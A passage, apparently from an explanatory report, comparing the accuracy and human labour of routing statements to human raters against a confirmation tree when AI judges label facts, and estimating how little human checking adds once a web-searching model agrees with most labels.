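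Routing can also take less labour than the confirmation tree. If errors were independent, the tree would be right about 89.2% of the time with DeepMind's judge and its raters from the first experiment, and routing achieved 89.3%. But the tree would need someone to check every sentence, while routing needed people for only 15% of them, although five or six people rated each of those.

People may improve accuracy less as AI judges get better. Agarwal and colleagues used their 2024 data on human answers to predict the effect of dividing the work between people and GPT-5.6 Sol, which matched 86.4% of the labels when it could search the web. The best arrangement would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but would improve accuracy by only 0.4 points. Even that small gain is uncertain, because when the researchers checked 20 of the cases in which Sol disagreed with the label, they found the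 label wrong or ambiguous in 12.
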